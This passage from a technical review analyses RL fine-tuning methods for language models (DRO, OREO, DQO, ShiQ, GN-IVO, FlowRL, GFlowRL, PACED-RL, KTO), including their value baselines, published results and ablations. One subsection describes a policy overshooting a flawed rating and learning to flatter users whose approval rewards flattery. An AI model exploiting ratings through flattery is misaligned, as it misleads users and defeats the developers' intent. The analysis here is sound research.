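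Cao and colleagues argue that a small downward shift can be useful even when the correct baseline is available. Their baseline is the fitted value V^π minus a constant δ. The update then equals a multiple of the gradient of the variance loss from the previous section, plus δ times the gradient for imitating the logged responses. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets AsymRE's lowered baseline similarly, as ordinary REINFORCE plus imitation of an older policy.

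The shift makes the average error on the logged data equal to δ by construction, so k = δ and the policy maximises J minus (δ/2) times the chi-squared divergence from the data. The experimenter can therefore set the strength of the pull directly by choosing δ. When V is wrong and stays fixed, k depends on the final policy and is harder to control.

Cao and colleagues call this pessimism, a standard idea in learning from fixed data. Rare responses in the data have uncertain ratings, and a policy that searches for high ratings tends to find ones that are too high by chance. A pessimistic method therefore assumes that rare responses are as bad as the data allow. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, the shifted update solves a game in which the policy maximises its score while an opponent picks the least favourable reward function that still fits the data.

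The shift reduces how much of the response space the data must cover. Without it, the guarantee requires the data to cover every policy the model could represent, which is unrealistic for language. With the shift, the trained policy does nearly as well as any single policy the data covers well. In both cases the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts.

The second guarantee requires the shift to shrink as 1/√n. The shift is also very small. With 10,000 prompts and four responses to each, the formula gives δ = 0.00375. The set of possible policies must also contain the mixtures formed by multiplying powers of two policies and renormalising, which may not hold for neural networks. Finally, the formulas divide by the number of responses per prompt minus one, so each prompt needs at least two responses. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover prompts with only one rated response,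 although the pull towards the data is the same for any number of responses.

### Optimising too hard against a flawed rating

Real ratings differ systematically from what developers want, so overshooting π* can do more harm than just wasting some of the divergence budget. Suppose the single approved response to the hard prompt gets its thumbs-up because it flatters the user. With the same τ, a correct V raises its probability from 0.100 to 0.232, while V = 0.571 raises it to 0.404. Someone who chose τ to limit this kind of exploitation would get much less protection than expected, but only on prompts where V is too high.

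Errors in the value estimate are especially likely to bias the policy on hard prompts, where approval is rare. A value network that cannot distinguish these prompts from others will predict a value close to the overall average, which is too high for them. One unusual feature, such as flattery, can also separate the few approved responses to these prompts from the rest.

A low V keeps the policy near the data. This helps when rare responses get ratings that are too high by chance, which is the problem pessimism addresses, but not when users consistently approve of the wrong thing. If the logs are already full of flattery, keeping the policy near them teaches the model to flatter.

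Since k is the average error on logged responses, one can partly measure the direction of the bias by averaging r − V − τℓ over held-out records for a group of similar prompts. A clearly negative average suggests that V is too high for the group, and a positive one suggests that it is too low.

This check fails when the policy can write responses that μ never produces. Suppose the reference policy gives probability 0.4 to a good response with rating 1, 0.4 to a bad one with rating 0, and 0.2 to a third, unrated response. The data contains the first two in equal numbers, and τ = 1.

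| Fixed V | Good response | Bad response | Unrated response | Average error on logged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.680 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.620 | 0.585 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.147 | 0.453 | 0 |

Any V above 0.397 fits the logged ratings perfectly, because the policy can move its remaining probability to the unrated response without increasing the loss. At V = 1, almost half of the policy's output is text that no user has rated, and the good response is no more likely than before training. The loss is zero, so training does not correct V. The only sign of the error in the training data is that logged responses become less likely on average, with a mean log-ratio of −0.12 at V = 0.620 and −0.50 at V = 1.

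## Values at every token or reasoning step

A value that depends only on the prompt produces one error for the whole response, and that error multiplies the gradient of every token. If a 300-token solution to a math problem goes wrong at token 250, the update penalizes the 249 correct tokens before it as much as the mistake. Several methods try to avoid this by estimating a soft value for every partial response as well as for the prompt.

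### The soft value of an unfinished answer

Let s_t be the prompt followed by the first t − 1 tokens of the response, and let ℓ_t be the log-ratio of token t. The path consistency equation, applied from position t to the end, gives

V*(s_t) = r(x,y) − τ Σ_{i≥t} ℓ_i

when the policy is π*. Here V*(s_t) is τ times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/τ) over the reference model's completions of s_t. At t = 1 this is the prompt-level equation. The equation for a single token, derived earlier, is

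V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t) = τℓ_t,

so the optimal policy raises a token's log-probability in proportion to how much the token raises the value. In the earlier two-token example, the value goes from 0.62 to 0.93 if the response begins with A and to 0.16 if it begins with B.

Suppose the policy is still at the reference and a response that begins with B gets a thumbs-up. A prompt-level value gives both tokens an error of 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. With a value at each prefix, the second token's error is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, because it led to a thumbs-up after a poor first token. The first token's error on this response is still 0.38, but nine in ten responses that begin with B are rejected and contribute −0.62 each, so its average error is −0.52.

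### OREO

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, introduced OREO, which trains a value network on every prefix. For a response with final reward R, the error at position t is

C_t = R − V_φ(s_t) − τ Σ_{i≥t} ℓ_i.

The value loss is the average of C_t² over the tokens. The policy loss uses the same errors but treats the log-ratios after token t as constants, so each C_t contributes a gradient only through token t. Otherwise the last token of a 300-token response would receive a gradient from 300 errors and the first token from only one.

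The policy loss also includes α times the average KL divergence from the reference at each position. π* already minimises the squared loss, so this term moves the solution towards the reference. Wang and colleagues include it to stabilise training.

They also tried two coarser versions. The step-level version treats a line or sentence of reasoning as one action. (*Direct Value Optimization* (2025) also divides reasoning into steps and trains the policy on an estimated value for each.) The response-level version trains the policy on C₁ alone, so its policy loss is the same as DRO-V's except for the added KL term.

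The models generated their own training responses. For each problem in GSM8K and in MATH, a set of competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model generated 10 solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model generated 16, of which the team kept at most eight. A correct final answer received a reward of 1. For a third task, ALFWorld, in which an agent does household chores in a text-based simulator, the team used a 2-billion-parameter model. The rejection sampling baseline imitates only the successful responses. The table gives the percentage of problems solved or tasks completed.

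| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B | MATH, 7B | ALFWorld, seen rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 | – | – |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 | 80.7 | 79.1 |

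OREO scored highest everywhere, though its lead in seen rooms was two tasks out of 140. In unseen rooms, it completed 13 more of the 134 tasks than DPO did. The comparison with KTO is weak because the 7B run used a learning rate 50 times lower than Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for models of about that size.

The baselines did not include DRO, so the response-level version is the closest substitute. That version did worse than the token-level version on both mathematics sets. The step-level version did about as well as the token-level one and slightly better on GSM8K. These results support using values at prefixes, but the response-level version worked best with α = 0.3, the largest setting tried, so further tuning might have narrowed the gap.

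### What the value network learned

In theory, V_φ(s_t) estimates the soft value. But OREO used a temperature of 0.03, at which soft values differ little between good and bad prefixes. A prefix from which the reference model would succeed 90% of the time has a soft value of 0.997, and one from which it would succeed 10% of the time still has a soft value of 0.931.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, the trained network's estimate fell from 0.816 to 0.385 after a wrong arithmetic step. If 0.385 were a soft value, the reference model would have had about one chance in a billion of recovering. The network had more likely learned something close to the average success rate of the logged continuations, which is the fitted value while the policy remains near the reference.

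The policy's log-ratios also imply a change in value at each step, but these changes were generally much smaller than the value network's. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because a policy computes the probabilities of all next tokens from a single hidden state, which limits what it can express. Incomplete training is a simpler explanation, since to match a drop of 0.431 at τ = 0.03, the policy would have to make the wrong step about 1.7 million times less likely.

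An estimated success rate is still useful for choosing between partial answers. Wang and colleagues used the value network in a beam search that starts each round with seven partial solutions, generates seven next steps for each and keeps the seven results with the highest values. Compared with always taking the most likely token, this raised accuracy by a relative 11.4% on GSM8K and a relative 17.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. Much of the gain comes from extra computation, because the search generates 49 candidate steps for every step it adds. In ALFWorld, sampling several actions and taking the one with the highest value also helped, but sampling more than five added little.

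### Direct Q-function optimization

*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents nearly the same algorithm, called DQO. DQO defines the Q-value of a token as V(s_t) + τ log π(a|s_t), where π is the language model and V is a separate value network, as in DRO-V.

DQO adds a weight to each response, equal to the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference, capped at e. A setting, λ, controls the training target. At λ = 1, the target uses the actual final reward, as in OREO. Lower values mix in the value network's estimates for later positions.

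The team compared DQO with DRO directly, using 20 responses per problem. One of their models, Qwen2.5-QwQ, had extra training on long chains of reasoning and wrote much longer solutions than Gemma. Scores on AIME24, a 2024 competition, are averages over 30 sampled answers per problem.

| Model and benchmark | Rejection sampling | DRO | DQO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, GSM8K | 53.6 | 62.9 | 64.5 |
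| Gemma 7B, MATH | 21.7 | 24.6 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2 7B, GSM8K | 84.2 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2 7B, MATH | 57.5 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-QwQ 7B, GSM8K | 82.0 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-QwQ 7B, MATH | 71.4 | 66.9 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-QwQ 7B, AIME24 | 23.1 | 17.0 | 25.3 |

DQO's lead over DRO is small on the first two models and large on the one with long answers, as one would expect if credit assignment were the problem. But rejection sampling, which has no value network, also beat DRO on that model.

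The ablations, run on Gemma, raise further doubts about the role of prefix values. Without the probability weights in the policy loss, DQO scored at most 58.7% on GSM8K and 22.0% on MATH, both below DRO, so the weights account for DQO's advantage on that model. They limit the updates against wrong answers, much like the weights of Le Roux and colleagues.

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 cut accuracy from 64.5% to 60.2% on GSM8K and from 24.9% to 22.6% on MATH. At 0.95, a final reward 200 tokens away has a weight below 0.0001, so the target for most early tokens depends on the value network's estimates for the next few dozen positions. Those estimates evidently worked much less well than the real outcome. At λ = 1, the network is only a baseline at each position, and the differences between successive values do not enter the policy update.

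Ji and colleagues also tested intermediate rewards. They sampled 20 completions from prefixes of failed solutions and rewarded a prefix if any completion was correct. This raised greedy accuracy by 0.5 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH, a small gain for so much sampling.

### ShiQ and the spare number in the logits

ShiQ keeps a value at every token without a second network. Clavier and colleagues store it in the log-sum-exp of the logits, a number that can change without changing the model's probabilities. If v_θ(s_t) is the log-sum-exp for the model and v_ref(s_t) is the one for the reference, then

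V(s_t) = τ[v_θ(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)].

ShiQ squares the same error C_t as OREO, but uses this V instead of the network's output. Subtracting v_ref makes V start at zero everywhere, which addresses the difficulty Guo and colleagues had with pretrained models. Without the subtraction, the loss would produce updates even if every reward were zero.

Training against the final reward also saves time. If every logit were a separate parameter, a loss linking only neighbouring tokens would need one update per token to carry the reward back to the start of the response.

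ShiQ trains on single responses, but its policy and value share all their parameters. The same sharing hurt DRO badly. ShiQ may fare better partly because it subtracts the reference's log-sum-exp.

On dialogues rated by a reward model, ShiQ reached about the same rewards as contrastive policy gradient, which compares whole responses and has no token values. ShiQ did better on BFCL-V3, where a model calls software functions over several turns and each turn earns its own reward. In a toy grid with one reward along the way and another at the end, only ShiQ reliably found both, but the other methods were trained on trajectories with only terminal rewards. These results show that ShiQ can use intermediate rewards, which a thumbs-up on a finished answer doesn't provide.

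### GN-IVO: comparing prefixes within a group

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, argue against learning prefix values with a separate network, which takes memory and can destabilise training. Their method, GN-IVO, starts from a formula for the probability of a prefix under the optimal policy:

π*(prefix|x) / π_ref(prefix|x) = exp(V*(s_t)/τ) / Z(x).

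The ratio on the left reveals the value of the prefix up to the factor Z(x), which is the same for every prefix of one prompt. GN-IVO samples K responses to the prompt and cuts them all at the same random position. Let ρ_i be the ratio for prefix i under the current policy, and let w_i be exp(R_i/τ) divided by the sum of these terms over the group. The loss is

−Σ_i w_i log (ρ_i / Σ_j ρ_j).

Z(x) cancels from the fraction. Prefixes that often lead to high rewards receive larger weights on average, so training makes them more likely.

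Choi and colleagues prove that the loss recovers the soft values up to a constant, but their proof uses exp(R_i/τ) as the weight, without dividing it by the group's sum. Dividing changes the values that the loss recovers. Suppose that every response begins with one of two prefixes, that 90% of completions of one and 50% of the other earn approval, and that τ = 1. The two soft values differ by 0.315, but groups of two would train the policy towards a difference of 0.374. Larger groups reduce this error. With a single response, the weight after division is always 1 and the loss is zero, so GN-IVO can't learn from isolated ratings.

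The paper has the clearest 2026 comparison of DRO and OREO. For both methods, the model being trained generated responses during training, and reward models scored them. The table gives the best of three runs for Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion).

| Method | Assistant, Qwen | Summaries, Qwen | Image prompts, Qwen | Assistant, Llama | Summaries, Llama | Image prompts, Llama |
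|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 1.174 | 1.831 | 0.369 | 1.317 | 3.104 | 0.350 |
| OREO | 0.721 | 1.633 | 0.261 | 0.881 | 2.715 | 0.291 |
| GN-IVO, whole responses | 1.446 | 2.148 | 0.379 | 2.562 | 3.398 | 0.371 |
| GN-IVO, prefixes | 1.650 | 2.418 | 0.383 | 3.370 | 3.347 | 0.384 |

GN-IVO used several responses per prompt, while DRO and OREO used one, so its lead over them doesn't isolate the effect of removing the value network. The comparisons within each pair are more informative. Working with prefixes improved GN-IVO in five of six cases, but OREO did worse than DRO in all six. Choi and colleagues attribute OREO's weaker results to the difficulty of training an accurate value network for every token.

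On mathematics, OREO with one value per reasoning step matched or beat DRO in nine of ten single-answer comparisons, but its scores on the Llama model were almost identical to those of the untrained model.

### The cost of many values

Like DRO-V, OREO and DQO need a second large network. Learning token values took moderately more computation in Ji and colleagues' experiments. On eight A100 GPUs, DRO took 6 hours and DQO took 8 for the models with short answers. For the model with long answers, DRO took 10 hours and DQO took 12.

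Memorisation may be a more serious drawback. With 20 responses to a problem, V(x) has to fit 20 outcomes. Fifty tokens later, the responses have usually diverged, and each prefix has only one recorded continuation. A flexible network could then predict that response's own reward at every later position, leaving the policy nothing to learn there. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the estimate for a wrong solution falls from 0.67 to 0.10 at the first false equation. The solution came from the training set, so the network may partly have remembered that it failed. The estimate also rises back to 0.47 two lines later, although the solution is still wrong.

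Prefix values are most useful when good and bad answers share much of their text. Suppose a prompt has an average reward of 0.8, and a correct and an incorrect solution share a stretch from which half of all continuations succeed. With a baseline of 0.8, the shared tokens get an error of +0.2 from the correct solution and −0.8 from the incorrect one, so training suppresses all of them. With a baseline of 0.5, the errors cancel from the point where the success rate has fallen to half. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, call this interference between good and bad answers gradient entanglement. They found that the updates from good and bad answers oppose each other much more strongly on MATH than on film reviews or assistant dialogues.

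Their remedy predicts how training will change the policy and reduces the update against a wrong answer before that answer's probability has fallen. It uses no value network. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks from 46.3% to 51.8%. Some of the damage from poor credit assignment can therefore be avoided without estimating prefix values.

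The case for prefix values is weaker for thumbs-up ratings of ordinary chat replies. These replies are often shorter than a chain of reasoning, and their tone or helpfulness rarely depends on one decisive token. None of these teams trained on ratings from a product's users. The closest test is Choi and colleagues' assistant task, where DRO, which uses one value per prompt, beat OREO, which uses a value per token, on both models.

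## Learned normalizers in trajectory-balance training

The prompt-level equation also reached language models through generative flow networks. Methods from this field train a small network to predict log Z(x) while training a language model on mathematics or programming. Results from experiments in 2026 seem to conflict on whether the small network learns anything useful.

### From flow networks to the DRO loss

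A generative flow network (GFlowNet) builds an object, such as a molecule, one step at a time. Training aims to make the probability of each finished object proportional to its reward R. The name comes from picturing probability as water in a branching system of pipes. A total flow Z enters at the start and splits at each step according to the policy, and the amount that reaches each finished object should equal its reward. Z is then the sum of all the rewards, which makes it a partition function. Trajectory balance, a condition that Malkin and colleagues proposed in 2022, states this for one complete path:

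Z × (product of the forward probabilities) = R × (product of the backward probabilities).

The backward probabilities are there because a molecule can be assembled in several orders. A text written from left to right has only one order, so they all equal 1 and the condition becomes Z(x) π(y|x) = R(x,y). Choosing R(x,y) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) turns this into the formula for π*. The trajectory-balance loss takes logarithms and squares the difference between the two sides:

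L_TB = (log Z_φ(x) + log [π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/τ)².

Now multiply the expression in brackets by τ. The first term becomes τ log Z_φ(x), which is V_φ(x). The second becomes τ times the log-ratio, and the third becomes r. The result is −C, where C is the DRO error r − V_φ − τℓ. Since the DRO loss for one record is ½C²,

L_TB = C²/τ² = (2/τ²) × ½C².

The two losses therefore have the same minimum, at π* and V*. They differ in how fast the policy and the normalizer learn relative to each other, because the normalizer network outputs log Z in trajectory balance and V in DRO. With equal learning rates, a plain gradient step on the trajectory-balance loss moves log Z_φ and the policy's logits by similar amounts. The same step on DRO's joint loss moves V_φ/τ about 1/τ² times as far as the logits. Trajectory balance thus avoids the imbalance that Richemond and colleagues corrected by rescaling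 the policy gradient.

The bigger difference is that DRO trains on a fixed log, while the methods below sample fresh responses, called rollouts, from the current policy, usually 8 or 16 per prompt. A program then rates each response by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on code. Because ratings are easy to obtain and each prompt has several responses to compare, a learned normalizer is optional.

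### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, used trajectory balance to keep a model's reasoning varied. They were concerned that methods that only maximise reward tend to settle on one way of solving a problem and neglect other valid ones. A policy that matches π* instead keeps some probability on every correct solution.

The theory behind FlowRL includes a proof that, when the responses come from the current policy, the expected gradient of the trajectory-balance loss is twice the gradient of KL(π ‖ π*). The proof works for any value of log Z_φ, because a baseline drops out of the expected gradient on-policy. So in this theory, the network that learns log Z_φ has no effect on the average policy update.

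The network is small, unlike DRO-V's. It has three layers, each as wide as the language model's hidden state, and starts from random weights. It takes the language model's final-layer hidden states, averaged over the prompt's tokens, and outputs a single number.

The loss also needed changes for long chains of reasoning. With |y| for the number of tokens in the response, it is

L = w (log Z_φ(x) + ℓ/|y| − r̂/τ)².

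Dividing the log-ratio by the length keeps responses of up to 8,192 tokens from producing very large gradients. The importance weight w is π_θ/π_old, where π_old is the version of the policy that generated the responses. FlowRL needs this weight because it reuses each batch for several updates, and it clips the weight to stay near 1. The term r̂ is the reward after subtracting the mean reward of the prompt's group of rollouts and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The paper writes 1/τ as β and sets β to 15.

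Standardising the rewards leaves the network little to learn, because r̂ averages zero within a group whether the prompt is easy or hard. If the weights are close to 1, the best log Z_φ is therefore minus the average log-ratio per token, which is zero at the start of training and normally stays small. By comparison, the reward terms r̂/τ are about +15 and −15 when half the group is correct.

Zhu and colleagues compared FlowRL with GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that learns a value network for the current policy. Their headline gains on mathematics, 10.0 points over GRPO and 5.1 over PPO, come from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. With 7 billion parameters, the gains were 3.2 and 3.7 points. These gains were also uneven, with FlowRL scoring 10 points higher than GRPO on MATH-500 but 10 points lower on AMC23. FlowRL beat both methods on all three programming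 benchmarks.

In the ablations, removing the importance weights lowered the 7B average from 35.6% to 26.7%, below GRPO's 32.5%. Other ablations varied 1/τ or used a loss that combines trajectory balance with PPO. None removed the log Z network, so the results do not show whether it contributed to the gains.

### Replacing the network with noise

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, ran the missing test. (Two of them, Xiaodong Liu and Jianfeng Gao, had also co-written the FlowRL paper.) At each training step, they replaced log Z_φ with a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, chosen to match the values the trained network had produced. The 7B model's average on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.19%, against 35.63% with the learned network. (One passage in the paper gives the second figure as 35.61%.)

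They attribute this to the two networks' very different starting points. The policy is pretrained and needs only a few hundred small updates, while the log Z network has to learn from scratch in the same number of steps. They argue that for most of training, the log Z network's output is little better than a random function of the prompt.

The table compares the noise variant with the other methods, including GFlowRL, the paper's proposed replacement. The mathematics columns show averages over six benchmarks.

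| Method | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 32B | LiveCodeBench, 7B | Codeforces rating, 7B | HumanEval+, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.98 | 43.25 | 35.10 | 1403 | 82.32 |
| GRPO | 32.48 | 38.34 | 32.75 | 1314 | 80.13 |
| FlowRL | 35.63 | 48.39 | 37.43 | 1549 | 83.28 |
| FlowRL with noise for log Z | 36.19 | 44.73 | – | – | – |
| GFlowRL | 40.92 | 50.42 | 38.62 | 1646 | 84.93 |

The 32B result, which appears only in an appendix, weakens the case because noise lowered the score by 3.7 points. Even at 7B, where the average was stable, scores on individual benchmarks changed greatly in both directions. The noise variant gained 8.1 points on AMC23 and lost 5.1 on Minerva.

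The comparison may also be uneven. The FlowRL scores match those Zhu and colleagues published on every benchmark, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them. The original FlowRL runs used 8 rollouts per prompt, but the later paper's hyperparameters specify 16. The two papers also sampled test answers with different settings. If the noise variant trained on 16 rollouts per prompt, the extra rollouts could have offset some of the harm from the noise.

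The noise was also small. With reward terms of about ±15 in a half-correct group, an error with a standard deviation of 1 rarely changes the sign of an update and barely changes its size. The test shows that FlowRL tolerates errors of about this size in log Z, but it doesn't show that the value of log Z never matters.

The result for a variant called "ConstantLogZ" is hard to reconcile with the noise test. It averaged only 25.34%, barely above the untrained model's 23.02%. If it used a constant near 0.5, it should have done at least as well as random numbers scattered around 0.5. The paper gives no value for the constant, and its main text seems to attribute the same result to the variance loss, which has no explicit normalizer. FOR, an earlier method that learns one log Z for all prompts, averaged 29.53%.

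### Exploding gradients

The second criticism of the learned network is that it makes training unstable. Liu and colleagues examined the public training log of a FlowRL run and found that the gradient norm exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps. Its median over the remaining steps was about 1,100. The norm averaged 0.24 for GRPO and 0.07 for GFlowRL, and never exceeded 6.2 in either.

These numbers show that something in FlowRL was badly scaled, but they don't establish that the log Z network was the cause. The paper doesn't report gradient norms for the noise variant, which has no such network and would be the obvious comparison. The listed settings also clip gradients to a maximum norm of 1, so a spike sends one update in a poor direction without making it millions of times larger.

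Failures on larger models are more persuasive evidence of a practical problem. FlowRL failed to converge on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, at both sizes tried, 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. GFlowRL trained successfully on both. On mathematics, it averaged 78.3% with the smaller model, compared with 75.8% for GRPO, and 83.4% with the larger, compared with 82.4%, even though it trained the larger model for only 30 steps and GRPO trained it for 100. But GFlowRL changes more than the normalizer, so these runs don't show which change fixed the problem.

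### The mean over the rollout group

GFlowRL replaces the network with an average over the G rollouts for the same prompt:

log Ẑ(x) = (1/G) Σ_i [r_i/τ − ℓ_i],

where ℓ_i is the log-ratio of rollout i under π_old, the policy that wrote it. Training treats this number as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. At the start, when every log-ratio is zero, subtracting it amounts to comparing each reward with the group's mean, much as GRPO does.

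In DRO's terms, τ log Ẑ estimates the fitted value. With fresh responses, its expected value is the current policy's score J(π), which equals V* only once the policy has reached π*. Before that it can be far too low, though this hardly matters on-policy. Suppose that 1/τ = 8, as in the GFlowRL experiments, and that a quarter of the reference policy's answers are correct. The group mean log Ẑ starts at about 2.0, while the true log Z is log(0.75 + 0.25e⁸) = 6.6. Liu and colleagues call their formula a Monte Carlo estimate of log Z, but they prove that the two agree only when training has converged.

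As printed, the method uses the log-ratio of the whole response in the estimate but divides it by length in the loss. If the tokens of a 1,000-token response are on average 0.5% more likely under the policy than under the reference, the estimate includes a term of −5 where the loss has one of 0.005. Because of this mismatch, the errors in a group no longer average zero.

Length normalization also changes the target policy of both FlowRL and GFlowRL. Liu and colleagues show that if all responses have L tokens, the policy that minimizes the loss has 1/τ multiplied by L. With 1,000 tokens and FlowRL's 1/τ of 15, the effective temperature is 1/15,000, so the exact solution would almost never give a wrong answer to a problem the reference model can solve. Training for a few hundred steps presumably stops far short of this solution. When lengths vary, the target also depends on length in a way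 a single normalizer cannot correct.

GFlowRL also clips each response's error before using it in the loss. Without clipping, the 7B average was 37.0%, compared with 40.9% for the full method in the main results. The unclipped average was only 1.4 points above FlowRL and 0.8 above the noise variant, so clipping may explain more of GFlowRL's lead than the new estimate of log Z does. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper says that its ablations ran for 100 steps, and the full method averaged 38.2% in another of them. If the unclipped run was equally short, clipping added about 1.2 points instead of 3.9.

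The clipping may even make the normalizer's exact value almost irrelevant. The hyperparameter table lists 0.2 and 0.28 under the symbols that the clipping formula uses for its limits. If those are the limits, nearly every error would exceed them, since the errors start at +4 and −4 in a group with 0/1 rewards where half the responses are correct. The update would then depend mostly on whether a response scored above or below log Ẑ, and hardly on the size of the difference.

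### Using the network to predict difficulty

*Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) introduces PACED-RL, a method that uses the learned network to predict how often the model will solve a problem it hasn't yet tried. A group mean can't be used for this.

They make two changes to the FlowRL loss that matter here. Rewards stay at 0 or 1 instead of being standardised, and the reference policy is π_old, which resets at every step, instead of the original model. Setting the derivative of the expected loss with respect to log Z to zero gives

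τ log Z_fit(x) = p(x) + τ KL(π_old ‖ π_θ),

where p(x) is the share of π_old's answers that are correct. (The paper writes β for τ and sets it to 0.05.)

This is the fitted value from the DRO analysis, with π_old as both the data policy and the reference. The mean rating is then the success rate, and the average log-ratio gives the KL term. Kim and colleagues call this value the optimal partition function, but it differs greatly from the true soft value at their temperature.

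| Success rate p | Fitted value, with π_θ = π_old | Soft value V* at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.885 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.965 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.995 |

A network that had learned the true log-partition function would give almost the same number for easy and hard problems. PACED-RL can estimate the success rate from the network's output because the policy barely moves before the reference resets, so the network never has to learn V*. PACED-RL reports that the average KL term stayed below 0.004.

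The predictions are useful but rough. After about 20 steps, their correlation with observed success rates was above 0.5 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Kim and colleagues also tested pairs of similar-looking problems in which a small edit makes one much harder. The network identified the harder problem in 65% to 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

At each step, PACED-RL scores every prompt in the training set and picks the 128 with predicted success rates closest to 0.5, where earlier work had found that models learn most efficiently. Scoring about 40,000 prompts took at most 0.11 seconds of a training step that lasted over five minutes. The method also saves correct answers for reuse, prioritizing problems where the prediction was furthest off.

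The table compares average scores on five mathematics benchmarks with those of two other ways of choosing prompts. MoPPS records past success on each prompt. LILO generates answers to four times as many prompts as it needs and keeps those closest to a 50% success rate.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Rollouts relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.1 | 37.2 | 1 |
| FlowRL | 27.1 | 36.5 | 1 |
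| MoPPS | 30.4 | 38.6 | 1 |
| LILO | 31.2 | 40.1 | 4 |
| PACED-RL | 32.1 | 40.1 | 1 |

PACED-RL matched or beat LILO with a quarter of the rollouts. But without the saved answers, it averaged 30.2% on the smaller model, about the same as MoPPS, which uses a record of past results. The learned network therefore chose prompts roughly as well as that record did.

FlowRL did worse than GRPO on both models, contrary to the original FlowRL results. Kim and colleagues used different base models, and they cut responses off at 3,072 tokens because of limited computing resources.

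The paper also tested FlowRL with a group estimate in place of the learned network. This version improved faster than ordinary FlowRL and reached higher accuracy, which supports the choice of a group mean in GFlowRL. PACED-RL did better than both, but it also chose its prompts and reused old answers, so the comparison doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that learning the partition function is more effective than estimating it from a batch. The group estimate can't predict a prompt's difficulty before the model has generated any responses to it.

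### Do the two findings conflict?

The noise test suggests that FlowRL's log Z network learned almost nothing, while the correlations show that PACED-RL's similar network learned success rates fairly well. These findings can both be true because FlowRL standardises its rewards, which removes the success rate from the network's target, while PACED-RL uses raw rewards, which keep it there. Learning rates may also matter. FlowRL gives a single rate of 0.000001, while PACED-RL trained its log Z network at 0.0001, a hundred times the rate for its policy. If FlowRL's log Z network used the lower rate, a few hundred steps would hardly have changed its random starting weights.

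Neither finding is strong evidence about whether DRO needs a learned value for fixed, offline ratings. This is an inference, since none of these experiments trained on such data. Their responses were nearly on-policy, so errors in log Z mostly added noise, whereas on logged data they cause bias. With length normalisation, a positive error also slightly favours longer responses. The policy update is linear in V, so random values redrawn at every step would act on average like their mean. Testing the value network against random values on logged ratings would therefore amount to comparing it with a constant.

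The argument that training is too short to learn the normalizer also applies poorly to DRO-V, whose value network trained for 20,000 to 40,000 steps, compared with the few hundred of a typical reasoning run. GFlowRL's remedy cannot be used with one response per prompt, because the rating would cancel out of the loss.

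## One reference point for all prompts: KTO and binary classifier optimization

The simplest alternative to a value network is a single number for the whole dataset or the current batch. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) and binary classifier optimization (BCO) both use one with thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Neither needs a second network, and researchers have tested KTO on larger models than those used to test DRO-V. But the number is the same for a prompt that almost any answer satisfies and one where almost every answer fails. The usual test datasets largely hide this weakness.

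### The KTO loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues based KTO on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and they become less sensitive as the gain or loss grows. KTO treats the log-ratio ℓ of a response as the outcome. With σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the loss on one record is

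λ_D [1 − σ(τ(ℓ − z₀))] for a thumbs-up,

λ_U [1 − σ(τ(z₀ − ℓ))] for a thumbs-down.

The paper writes β for τ and introduces it as a measure of risk aversion, though in practice it also controls how far the policy drifts from the reference.

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference policy, which equals the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. Measuring it would mean sampling new responses at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero:

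z₀ ≈ max(0, (1/m) Σ_i log [π_θ(y_{i+1}|x_i) / π_ref(y_{i+1}|x_i)]).

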